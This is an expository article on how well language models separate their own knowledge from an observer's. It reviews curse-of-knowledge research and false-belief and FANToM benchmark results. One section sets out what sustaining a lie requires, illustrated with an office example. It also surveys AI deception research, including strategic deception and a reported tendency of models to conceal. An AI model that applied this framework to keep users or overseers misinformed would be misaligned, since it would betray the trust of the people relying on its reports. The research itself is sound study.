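# How well language models keep their own knowledge separate from an observer's

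## What it means to keep one's own knowledge apart from an observer's

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many game characters, tutoring programs and automated assistants. In most of these jobs, the model has more information than the person it is talking to or the character it is speaking for, and it can do the job properly only if it keeps its own knowledge separate from theirs.

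*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which a character who speaks no Spanish overheard two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror was hidden in the warehouse. When a companion asked what they had said, the character replied that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. The character could not have known this, but Google's Gemma-4-31B, the model playing the character, had the Spanish sentence in its input and can translate Spanish. When Zhang added a line to the scene's data stating that the character had not understood the speech, the reply no longer mentioned the mirror.

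The *observer* is the person or system whose knowledge the model has to track. It may be a user, an overseer, another player or, as in the warehouse scene, a character whose lines the model writes. *Privileged information* is what the model knows and the observer does not. An *information asymmetry* is a situation in which two parties have access to different facts. Saying that a model knows a fact means only that the fact is in its input or that training has left the model able to state it.

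### Sally, Anne and the marble

Psychologists studied this separation in children long before anyone could study it in machines. Premack and Woodruff coined the term *theory of mind* in 1978, as Leslie (1994) recounts, for the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. The best-known test of this ability is the *false-belief test*, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983 with a puppet play. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used their method to study autism in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*

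Leslie (2000) tells the story in its usual form. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back wanting her marble. Where will she look?

Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, but it was moved to the box without her seeing. Asked where she will look, a child who simply reports where the marble is will say "the box". To say "the basket", the child has to keep track of both the real location and Sally's outdated belief, and then answer from her belief. That belief is reasonable given what she saw, but the test only works because it is false. If it were true, Sally would look where the marble is, and a child with no notion of her mind would still answer correctly.

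Most children pass the Sally-Anne test by about the age of four. Careful versions add a control story in which Sally stays and sees the object moved to the box, so "the box" is the correct answer. Without this control, a child could pass by always naming the first hiding place. Researchers have since tested language models on such stories, and OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

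### The curse of knowledge

Adults find the Sally-Anne question trivial, but their own knowledge can still affect their judgement of what a less informed person knows or will do. This tendency is called the *curse of knowledge*. The term comes from Robin Hogarth, and Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) popularised it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. Economists had generally assumed that better-informed people can reproduce the judgement of less-informed people by ignoring the extra facts. Camerer and colleagues tested whether people do this when money depends on it.

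The researchers first gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and paid them for accurate forecasts of the 1980 earnings. Two months later they ran two markets, each with nine traders. The traders saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and they bought and sold assets that paid out the average of the students' forecasts. Knowing the true earnings was therefore no use to a trader, because the payout depended only on the forecasts of people who had not seen them.

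The paper expresses the bias with a single number. Let *X* be the 1980 earnings, *I*₀ what the forecasters knew and *I*₁ what the traders knew, which is everything in *I*₀ plus the answer. A trader's estimate of the forecast is then

*w* · E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) · E(*X* | *I*₀).

A trader with *w* = 0 ignores the extra knowledge completely, and one with *w* = 1 treats the forecasters as if they had seen the answer too. Prices settled in between, and the data ruled out both extremes. One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, suggests how the error might arise. Its earnings per share were $3.37 in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980, and its report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. A trader who knows the 1980 figure may suppose that any reader would have added the 30 cents back, although the remark stands out only to someone who already has the answer.

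Camerer and colleagues also gave the estimating task to MBA students outside a market. Thirteen of them heard the correct average after every guess, and they did no better than nineteen who were paid for accuracy but got no feedback. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half. Control students who had not seen the 1980 earnings guessed the forecasters' average with no systematic error. So people could do the task, and the distortion came from knowing the earnings.

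People also fail to anticipate this bias. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, asked participants to predict how long someone else would need to solve a puzzle. Solvers took 422 seconds on average, including those who ran out of time. Predictors guessed 281 seconds if they had not seen the solution and 216 if they had, and those who had seen it earned less. When other participants could choose which kind of predictor their own pay would depend on, 62 percent chose one who knew the solution. In a further experiment the bias shrank with practice and feedback, which is in some tension with the 1989 result. The kind of feedback may matter. Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021), in *Lifting the curse of knowing*, found that narrative feedback reduced people's bias on later judgements but feedback on accuracy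 alone did not.

Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, brought the two lines of research together by giving adults a harder version of the Sally-Anne story. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who knew only that the violin was in "another container" gave the red one 23 percent on average, while those who knew it was in the red one gave it 34 percent, although Vicki had seen the same things in both versions. A third group learned that the violin was in the purple container, which stood in a spot Vicki had no reason to try, and this knowledge did not raise their ratings for that container. Birch and Bloom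 concluded that private knowledge distorts a prediction when it points to something the other person might plausibly do anyway.

Later studies have lowered the estimate of this effect but have not ruled it out. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the study seven times with a total of 3,074 participants. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The original study implied a *d* of 0.47, while the seven repetitions combined gave 0.20. In one repetition, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave red a higher rating, which private knowledge about red cannot explain. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, ran three experiments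 with about 1,300 participants and found a *d* of roughly 0.31. In their pooled results, the bias was about the same size when the searcher was a dog. Haskaraca, Proft and colleagues (2023), in *How robust are egocentric and altercentric interference effects in social cognition?*, found no effect in three online studies. They used a long sandbox instead of separate containers so that they could detect even a slight drift towards the object's true position, but they do not rule out that their method missed a real effect.

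On balance, the human bias looks real but modest in stories like Vicki's, where the text says who saw what. It is easier to show when people must estimate how a number or a puzzle looks to someone without the answer, perhaps because they then have no explicit belief to fall back on. In young children, it may account for much of the trouble with Sally's story. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear et al., 2021) found that younger children were as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief test that did not require them to overcome the curse of knowledge.

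### One input, many points of view

A person learns each fact at some time and place and often remembers who else was there, but a language model gets no such context. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the usual design, the Transformer, cuts the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes the whole sequence in one pass. During that pass, each token's internal representation takes in information from the text before it, so "bat" comes to mean the wooden kind if "baseball" appeared earlier. This blending makes the models good at language, but it also means that a sentence one party must not know about is still available when the model computes what that party says next.

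In ordinary use, the single sequence includes the operator's instructions, documents retrieved by search, hidden notes meant only for the model, and everything each speaker has said so far. Different people have seen different parts of it. Chat formats label who wrote each part but not who has read it. If a confidential memo sits above a customer's question, the only sign that the customer has not seen the memo is what the surrounding text states or implies.

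A model also has knowledge from training, which comes with even less of a record than its input does. In the warehouse scene, the sentence came from the input, but the model's ability to understand it came from training, and the character was supposed to hear it without understanding it. A model speaking as a medieval physician has the same difficulty setting aside germ theory.

A model does have a way to learn the distinction between its own knowledge and an observer's. It is first trained to predict the next token from the ones before, and in novels, plays and court transcripts a good prediction often depends on what the speaker has found out so far. Designers can also write the distinction into the input. Zhang explains that game systems record who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and pass this record to the model along with the scene. The model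 then has to apply the record even though the same input contains information the character shouldn't have.

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows private information affecting a judgement about someone else in an experiment much like the human ones. Pairs of model-backed agents bargained over several issues, each agent with a secret table of how many points every issue was worth to it. The researchers then gave the fixed transcripts to a model acting as an uninvolved reader and asked which issue mattered most to one of the bargainers. The reader also got its own points table, which had no bearing on the question. Given the same transcript, the reader named the right issue 66.6 percent of the time when its table matched the bargainer's and 51.6 percent when its table was the reverse. As when Sally has watched the marble move, the match between the two points of view made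 the reader look better at understanding another mind than it was.

Language models may make the same error as people for a different reason. One account of the human bias, which Farrar and Ostojić summarise, is that people start from their own view and adjust towards the other person's, but stop too soon. A model need not work this way. Its privileged information and the observer's are parts of one text, so we need to explain how it separates them at all.

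### Two opposite errors

The separation can fail in either direction. A *leak* occurs when privileged information affects words or choices that should not depend on it. The answer about the mirror is a leak, and so is saying that Sally will look in the box. Leaks in choices are harder to notice. Camerer and colleagues point to an example in earlier bargaining experiments, where one player knows how much money there is to divide and the other does not. The informed player would do best to make the same offer whatever the sum, since an offer that varies with the sum reveals information, but people offered more when there was more to divide.

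*Over-attribution of ignorance* is the reverse error, treating an observer as uninformed when the observer does know. An example is saying that Sally will look in the basket even though she watched Anne move the marble. A game character who is fluent in Spanish but claims not to have understood the mechanics makes the same mistake, as does an assistant that explains to a user the contents of the user's own letter. Anyone explaining something has to avoid both errors. Teachers, for example, can fit a lesson to a class only if they judge correctly what the students know (Tullis and Feder, 2022).

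Children seem to err mostly by assuming that others know what they know. In Birch and Bloom's *Children Are Cursed* (2003), three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when the children knew more than that person. A language model may well also make the opposite error, withholding information a character should have, because its designers can strictly instruct it to reveal nothing. If it then refuses every question, it will never leak, and a test that counted only leaks would give it full marks. Zhang therefore also measures *permitted use*, the share of replies that use the information when the character is fluent, has a translator or can hear the speech. A low leak rate is evidence of separation only if permitted use stays high.

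Deception requires the same ability, because a deceiver has to treat the other party's false belief as a goal, a point that Keller and Eisenmann take from Wimmer and Perner. A model that cannot keep its own knowledge from showing would tend to reveal the deception, especially if it had to maintain the other party's false belief through later questions.

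## What a sustained false impression asks of the deceiver

Keeping someone wrong about something for days takes several abilities, and a deceiver can fail at one while managing all the others. A small office lie shows what they are. Ruth, an assistant, has to carry a paper file across town to a client, Mrs Dunn, and leaves it on the tram. When her manager, Colin, asks how it went, she tells him that she handed it in at Mrs Dunn's reception desk. To keep Colin believing this, Ruth has to

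1. know what Colin has seen and heard;
2. infer what Colin therefore believes;
3. choose words and actions that fit that belief;
4. hold back everything else she knows;
5. update all of this as Colin learns more.

| Event | Ruth | Colin | Mrs Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00. Colin gives Ruth the file | Has the file | Thinks Ruth is taking it to the client | Expects it that day |
| 10:40. Ruth leaves it on the tram | Knows it is lost | Thinks it is on its way | Expects it that day |
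| 12:00. Ruth tells Colin she delivered it | Knows it is lost and that Colin thinks it arrived | Thinks the client has it | Still expects it |
| Tuesday, 9:00. Mrs Dunn phones Colin to ask where it is | Has not heard about the call | Knows the client has not seen it, and doubts Ruth | Knows Colin thought it had arrived |
| 11:00. Colin tells Ruth about the call | Knows that Colin knows | Waits for an explanation | No change |

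### Five ways to get caught

Suppose Colin saw Ruth at her desk at 11:15 on Monday. If she tells him that she was at Mrs Dunn's reception then, she has lost track of what he has seen. She may also remember everything he saw and heard but miss what follows from it. Colin thinks the client has the file, so by Tuesday he will expect the client's comments on it. If Ruth has not worked this out, his offer to ring Mrs Dunn will catch her unprepared.

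To fit her behaviour to Colin's belief, Ruth has to supply what an honest messenger would supply. He may ask who was on the desk, which someone who had been there could answer, or he may find her printing a second copy of a file that has supposedly arrived. She also has to hold back what an honest messenger could not know. If Colin grumbles on Monday afternoon that he should have kept a copy, and Ruth says that the file may still turn up, she reveals that it was lost.

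By eleven on Tuesday, Monday's story no longer works. If Ruth keeps saying that Mrs Dunn must be halfway through the file, she has failed to update her story. A new story, perhaps that the receptionist mislaid the file, has to fit both the phone call and everything Ruth said on Monday.

Between nine and eleven Ruth has a worse problem. She has not heard about the call, so if Colin casually asks whether Mrs Dunn was pleased with the file, she will answer as if he still believed her. Better reasoning would not help her, because she is missing a fact. A deceiver therefore needs some information about what the observer has learned, as well as skill in using it. An evaluator who catches a model this way has learned little about that skill.

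A slip can also have more than one cause. When Ruth says that the file may turn up, she may have forgotten that Colin does not know it is lost, or she may have remembered and let it slip anyway. Asking her privately what Colin knows would show which had happened.

### How children learn to keep a lie going

Developmental psychologists have found that these abilities emerge at different ages. Their standard method is the *temptation resistance paradigm*, in which a researcher tells a child not to peek at something, leaves the room, then returns and asks whether the child peeked. Preschoolers usually have to guess a hidden object, such as a toy, while older children play a trivia game with the answers within reach. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022) describes three acts of increasing difficulty. A child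 may cheat, may then lie about it, and, if the researcher asks for details, has to keep later answers consistent with the lie. Psychologists call this last skill *semantic leakage control*.

Trum, writing in the *McGill Reporter* about the psychologist Victoria Talwar's research, describes a child who fails to sustain a false impression. The child guesses that a hidden toy is a red dog and explains, "Because I saw it!" Older children feign ignorance or invent an innocent reason for knowing.

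Feigning ignorance requires reasoning about a *second-order* belief, which is a belief about someone's belief. Sally's belief about the marble is only *first-order*, a belief about the world. A child who has denied peeking should realise that the researcher now thinks the child doesn't know what the toy is, and should answer accordingly. Ruth needs the same reasoning to anticipate the question about the receptionist, since Colin believes she knows who was on the desk.

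Talwar and Kang Lee connected the two levels of belief to two stages of a lie. In their 2008 study of children aged three to eight, first-order understanding correlated with the initial denial, and second-order understanding correlated with keeping up the lie. In an earlier study with Gordon, they gave children aged six to eleven a trivia question with the answer in reach. Many who peeked and denied it revealed that they had peeked when questioned further. Older children and those with higher second-order scores were more consistent.

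Prodan and colleagues studied a more advanced ability in 196 children aged nine to eleven, the understanding that two people can interpret the same thing differently. One of their tests shows a child an ambiguous drawing and asks what two people who know nothing about it would think it was. Children who did better were more likely to cheat and lie, and were better at maintaining the lie. This ability can help someone who is lying to several listeners, because a classmate may accept a child's claim that he was ill while a teacher might ask his mother.

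These links are real but weak. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of .23 between lying and theory of mind, which means the two share about 5 percent of their variation. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021), a meta-analysis of 47 papers with 5,099 participants, found a correlation of .17, or about 3 percent. The correlations may be low partly because lying also takes a motive. Prodan and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores cheated less, and suggest that such children may be more aware that they could get caught.

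Lee and Imuta compared kinds of lying and found that theory of mind was linked most strongly with maintaining a lie and least strongly with telling one spontaneously. This fits Talwar and Lee's account. Lee and Imuta also found that lying was linked more strongly with first-order understanding than with second-order understanding, which fits the account less well. But that comparison covers lies of every kind, so second-order understanding could still matter most for lies that have to be maintained.

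Correlations cannot show that understanding minds makes lying possible, since both improve with age. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes an experiment that Genyue Fu, Lee and colleagues ran to test for causation. They used a hide-and-seek game to find three-year-olds who had not yet begun to lie, and trained some of them to think about mental states. The trained children began to deceive, and did so more than children who had learned about physical concepts instead. This is the best evidence that theory of mind helps to cause lying, although the lies were short ones in a game.

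Holding back the truth looks like a separate ability. Researchers measure it as part of *executive function*, the mental control that lets a person suppress an impulse and keep a plan in mind. In the meta-analysis of 47 papers, executive function was weakly linked to lying overall (.13), but the link was stronger for maintaining lies than for first lies. In *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception* (1998), three-year-olds often deceived when it took little self-control, such as when they could use a misleading picture. So some young children who fail to deceive may understand the task but blurt out the truth.

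The earliest lies may need almost none of this. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* notes that parents report first lies at about two and a half, long before most children pass a false-belief test, which makes it doubtful that these lies are deliberate attempts to plant a belief. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* followed children for about eight months, using a game where they could mislead the experimenter by pointing to an empty cup. Children who understood that other people can want different things were more likely to develop lying, while understanding that others may lack one's own knowledge predicted it only marginally. Klafka's doctoral dissertation found that by the age of four, children fit their lies to what the listener knows, which is roughly Ruth's first demand.

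### Does deception need a model of the listener?

Recent surveys of AI, including Keller and Eisenmann's, treat theory of mind, or something close to it, as a requirement for deception. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists three capabilities a system needs before it can deceive: perceiving the world and itself, planning strategically, and carrying out the plan.

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish *strategic deception*, in which a system selects misleading output because it serves an objective, from *behavioural deception*, in which misleading output is a side effect of training. To establish strategic deception, they want evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the listener as a way of advancing that objective, and that it chose its output for this reason. For example, a chatbot might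 tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because the sentence was plausible, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because it has a goal that the user's false belief serves. Only the third case requires a model of the user.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes this point with a thought experiment. One coin flip determines whether a system announces that it will trade on insider information, and a second determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and conceal it, which looks exactly like deceit. Yet the system has no model of the user, and nothing selected the concealment for its effect.

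Much of this dispute depends on definitions. Chen and colleagues define deception by its effects, not by intention, so even a coin can deceive. They count a signal as deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. They call deception *sustained* when the receiver's beliefs stay away from the truth over many steps in a way that benefits the sender.

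Coin flips rarely sustain a false impression, though. If Colin asks ten yes-or-no questions about the delivery, and only one answer to each fits the story, coin flips will fit the story on all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. A script does much better. Shkolnikov compares a model to someone reading out a misleading script that another person wrote. Such a reader can stay perfectly consistent without thinking about the listener, and so could a language model that only keeps each new sentence consistent with its earlier ones. The script fails when the observer learns something its writer did not foresee, such as Mrs Dunn's call. The case for a model of the listener is therefore strongest where the false impression has to survive new information, or where several observers know different things. The two language models that Shkolnikov tested did not behave like coin flips, since they leaned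 more towards concealment when the person asking did not already know the truth.

### Simple and demanding deceptions

Ruth had several ways to deceive Colin, and they differ in which of the five demands they make.

| Deception | What Ruth does | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Says nothing about the file | 4 |
| Short denial | Says "no" when Colin asks if anything went wrong | 4, and a little of 3 |
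| Misleading truth | Says that she took the tram to Mrs Dunn's on Monday | 1 to 4 |
| Lie under questioning | Describes handing the file over | 1 to 4, repeatedly |
| Lie kept up as news arrives | Explains Mrs Dunn's call | All five |

To deceive Colin by omission, Ruth only has to keep quiet. She does not need to know what he believes, although she would be wise to check that he has not already heard. Omission stops being simple when he asks her directly, because silence is then also an answer. It may never be simple for a language model, because news of the loss stays in its input.

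Ruth's statement that she took the tram to Mrs Dunn's is true, and it misleads Colin only if he infers the rest himself. Shi and colleagues call this *pragmatic distortion*, and Ruth can do it deliberately only if she can predict what he will infer. Researchers have hardly tested models on it. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test outright fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion.

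The longer a lie has to last, the more chances there are to slip. If Ruth has a one-in-fifty chance of giving herself away in each conversation with Colin, and the slips are independent, she has about a 36 percent chance of getting through fifty conversations. She can improve her odds by avoiding him, but a chatbot normally has to answer every message.

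## Testing whether a model can say what another party knows

To fool Colin, Ruth first had to know what he had seen and heard, and work out from that what he believed. The most direct way to test whether a language model can do this is to give it a story in which people know different things and ask who knows what. Right answers are harder to interpret than wrong ones, because a model can often produce them without keeping track of what anyone knows.

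### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 short false-belief stories. Half were versions of the Sally-Anne story, and half involved a misleading label. In one, a bag holds popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. The model then completed a sentence about what Sam believes. The 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40 percent of the stories, a January 2022 version solved 70 percent, and a November 2022 version, often called GPT-3.5, solved 90 percent.

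*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) makes small changes to two false-belief stories that remove the false belief. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability that she believed it held chocolate. The figure was 97 percent when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and 87 percent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 answered "basket" with 99 percent probability, although Mark had put it in the box.

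These errors suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually go, with people believing labels and looking for objects in their old place. Ullman argued that failures of this kind should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised the small ones. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories, and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails.

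Kosinski then made the test much stricter in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which pairs each false-belief story with three true-belief versions. In the true-belief versions of the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. All four versions are then repeated with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories has one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 correctly. Guessing between two answers each time would succeed, on average, once in 65,536 attempts.

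GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 percent when Kosinski revised the stories to remove unintended clues, and to 20 percent when he added versions in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent. Ullman was therefore largely right about GPT-3.5, whose success depended heavily on the character always being wrong. GPT-4 could usually tell when the character was right, which it could not have done by assuming the character was always wrong.

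Failing a true-belief version does not always mean that a model used a shortcut, however. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find where models went wrong. Often the models had not inferred that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, stating this in the story removed many of the errors. Those models may have been able to work out Sam's belief once they had the right facts about what she saw.

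### FANToM, a test built from conversations

Kosinski's stories state that Sam does not look inside the bag, but real conversations rarely include such statements. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) therefore built *FANToM*, a test made of conversations in which people come and go, so a model has to infer who heard what.

One test uses 256 small-talk conversations written by language models. Each starts with two or three people, and others join or leave as the subject changes. In one, while Kailey is away getting coffee, Linda tells David and Sally that she has a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and nobody mentions the breed again. The model being tested reads the whole conversation, so it knows the breed, but Kailey does not.

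For each such fact, GPT-4 wrote a question and two answers, one based on the part of the conversation the absent person missed and the other on the part they heard. Kim and colleagues turned these into three types of question about what people know, each in two formats.

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
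| Who can answer | Who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David and Sally |
| Who has access | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David and Sally |

The belief question has two versions, one offering a choice between two answers and one asking for a free reply. The other two types each have a version that asks for a list of names and one that asks a yes/no question about each person. The "who can answer" questions are slightly harder than the "who has access" questions because the model also has to find the fact itself.

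Kim and colleagues designed the belief question to catch a model that answers by matching words. The wrong answer, "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever", shares more words with the conversation than the right one. Each type of question also covers both people who know the fact and someone who does not, so a model that always answers "does not know" will fail too.

### Why the strict score is harsh

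All three question types depend on who was present when Linda mentioned the dog. Kim and colleagues reasoned that a model that had really worked this out would answer all of them correctly. Their strict score, "All", is the share of scenes in which a model gets every question right, excluding only the free replies.

This leaves five kinds of question: the two-answer belief question, two lists and two sets of yes/no questions. If a model answers each kind correctly 92 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in 0.92⁵, or about 66 percent, of scenes. If it made all its errors in the same scenes, it would get all five right in 92 percent of them. A score of 66 percent could therefore come from a model that answers each kind of question correctly 92 percent of the time, or from one that gets every question wrong in a third of the scenes.

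Human errors clustered by scene when eleven computer science students answered questions on 32 scenes for Kim and colleagues. The students got 93.8 percent of the belief questions right and 90.6 percent of each type of list. If their errors had been independent, their strict score would have been 77 percent. They scored 87.5 percent, or 28 of the 32 scenes. All eight mistakes fell in the other four scenes, as we would expect if people who misread a scene get most of its questions wrong.

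The students' figure is a little high, though, because they did not get the yes/no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for anyone who had already listed the names. A model has to answer these questions for nearly four people per scene on average, and one wrong answer fails the scene.

### Scores in 2026

In 2026 Lukas Frei reran FANToM on newer models, using 174 of its 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of easy and hard scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 67.4, compared with 12.3 for the best model in the original results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60.

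GPT-5.5 still scores 20 points below the students, but the size of that gap is uncertain. With 174 scenes, chance could easily move a score by seven points in either direction. The students' score is even less certain, because 28 correct scenes out of 32 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 72 to 95 percent. People probably do better than GPT-5.5 on this test, but perhaps not by much.

The models did much better on the belief question, where they choose between two answers, than on the list questions. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 between yes/no and list questions, while people scored about the same on every type. Frei suggests that people, unlike models, answer every question from one stable picture of the conversation.

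Part of the gap between scores on lists and on two-answer questions is arithmetic. A list is correct only if it is right about everyone, so a model that judges each of four people correctly 95 percent of the time will get only about 81 percent of the lists right, if its errors are independent. Guessing also gets half of the two-answer questions right but almost none of the lists. The students faced the same disadvantage and still did well on lists, so arithmetic does not explain the whole gap. However, the gap does not by itself show that a model's answers come from different representations of the scene.

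In *Jev-ToM* (2026), smaller models showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 77.4 percent of the FANToM questions about who knows what, but only 24.2 percent of the belief questions. It got 97.7 percent of the control questions right, so it had no general trouble with the conversations. Guessing between two answers would score about 50 percent, so the low belief score suggests that the model tended to choose the answer that matches the facts. It could often say that Kailey had not heard about the dog and still choose "golden retriever" as her belief.

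### Two ways of getting it wrong

Frei describes two patterns in the newer models' mistakes. In the first, an example of the curse of knowledge, the model ignores the fact that someone was absent. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about the trip, because Josue had told the group.

In the second pattern, the model counts someone as knowing a thing only if there is explicit proof. In one example, Tatianna joins a conversation and describes how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada praises her for turning a challenge into an opportunity while Cash is present. GPT-5.5 did not count Cash as knowing this because he had not said so. Frei found that this strict standard led models to fairly consistently leave people out of lists of who knows something, which is over-attribution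 of ignorance.

In 2023, when models listed who knew something, their more common error was to include people who did not know. Kim and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step reduced this error but made most of them more likely to leave out people who did know. The caution Frei saw may reflect the same trade-off.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* found a similar caution in GPT models. One of its tests asks about a *faux pas*, in which a speaker says something hurtful without knowing the fact that makes it hurtful. The GPT models did badly at first, but follow-up tests showed that they could work out what the speaker probably knew and were unwilling to commit to it. Meta's LLaMA2 seemed to do better than people, but it may simply have been inclined to answer that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas story.

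If a deceiver such as Ruth thought Colin knew more than he did, she would give the secret away, and if she thought he knew less, she would keep repeating a story he already knew was false.

### Errors in the answer key and the grading

Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may not be mistakes. In one scene Frei describes, Collin tells Elena about his family's New Year's Eve tradition. Elena leaves, and later Nina arrives and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. According to FANToM's answer key, Collin believes Nina does not know about the tradition, since she was not there when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Frei thought this answer was not obviously wrong.

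Jansen objected that such cases undermine the diagnosis. The answer key is based on who was present, but the model may be following who Collin thinks he is talking to, in which case it has not lost track of anyone's beliefs. Frei agreed that the two explanations compete and suggested that tests also examine the reasoning behind an answer. This would help evaluators recognise a different but equally valid reading, and spot right answers that a model reached by a shortcut.

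The way Kim and colleagues wrote the conversations may explain the confusion about Nina. Their instructions to the language model described anyone who joined as someone who "comes back after leaving the conversation", so a newcomer could announce a return to a conversation they had never been in.

The expected answer to another of their published examples is doubtful. Anna says she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then rejoins the conversation and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. According to the key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs, but it would be just as reasonable to say that Gina does not know. This matters little when the only other choice is the answer Gina could not have heard, but more in the free replies, where a sensible answer may differ from the expected one.

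Kim and colleagues asked human workers to check the answers to the two-answer belief questions, and removed the roughly 8.6 percent of question sets that the workers marked as wrong. Other benchmarks have also needed corrections. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a corrected version of MMToM-QA that replaces the names of objects and places with letters, because some of the original stories defied common sense.

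Grading is another source of error. Kim and colleagues graded yes/no replies by looking for set phrases, and counted "knows" as a yes. They graded free replies by which of the two prepared answers was closer in meaning, but found that nonsense, such as a repeated name, could be measured as closer to the correct one. They therefore also required a reply to share enough words with the correct answer. Frei thought these methods risked misjudging free text and instead used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, as the grader.

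This was probably an improvement, but the grader can make mistakes, and the strict score magnifies them. If it wrongly rejected 2 percent of correct answers, or if 2 percent of the answer key were wrong, nearly 10 percent of scenes answered perfectly would fail. The change of grader also means the 2023 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable, although it could hardly explain a rise from 12.3 to 67.4.

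### Controls against shortcuts

A test of whether a model can track what someone else knows needs the same story in several wordings, because a small change to the text can change the answer. An early version of Ullman's paper reported that GPT-3.5 predicted Sam would be delighted to find chocolate in the transparent bag. Ullman later discovered that his text had an extra space between two sentences. With a single space, the most likely answer changed to popcorn.

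*XToM* (2025) used translation, a more demanding form of rewording, to ask models the same questions in several languages. Its questions came from FANToM and ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne stories. On ToMi, the models' answers about facts were highly consistent across languages, but their answers about beliefs were much less so. FANToM showed a similar trend. So the models understood the stories in each language but had trouble working out what the characters believed. Without questions about plain facts, an evaluator running such a test cannot tell a failure to track beliefs from a failure to understand the story.

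True-belief versions catch a model that assumes everyone is wrong, but the evaluator has to choose them carefully. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers may have trained newer models specifically on theory-of-mind tests. They propose the transparent container as a check, since a model trained on those tests would probably still attribute a false belief to someone who can see what is inside. But Pi and colleagues' results show that a model can also fail this check because it does not connect transparency with seeing. Having Sam open the bag and look inside, as Kosinski did, is safer because the model then does not need to know that people can see through clear plastic.

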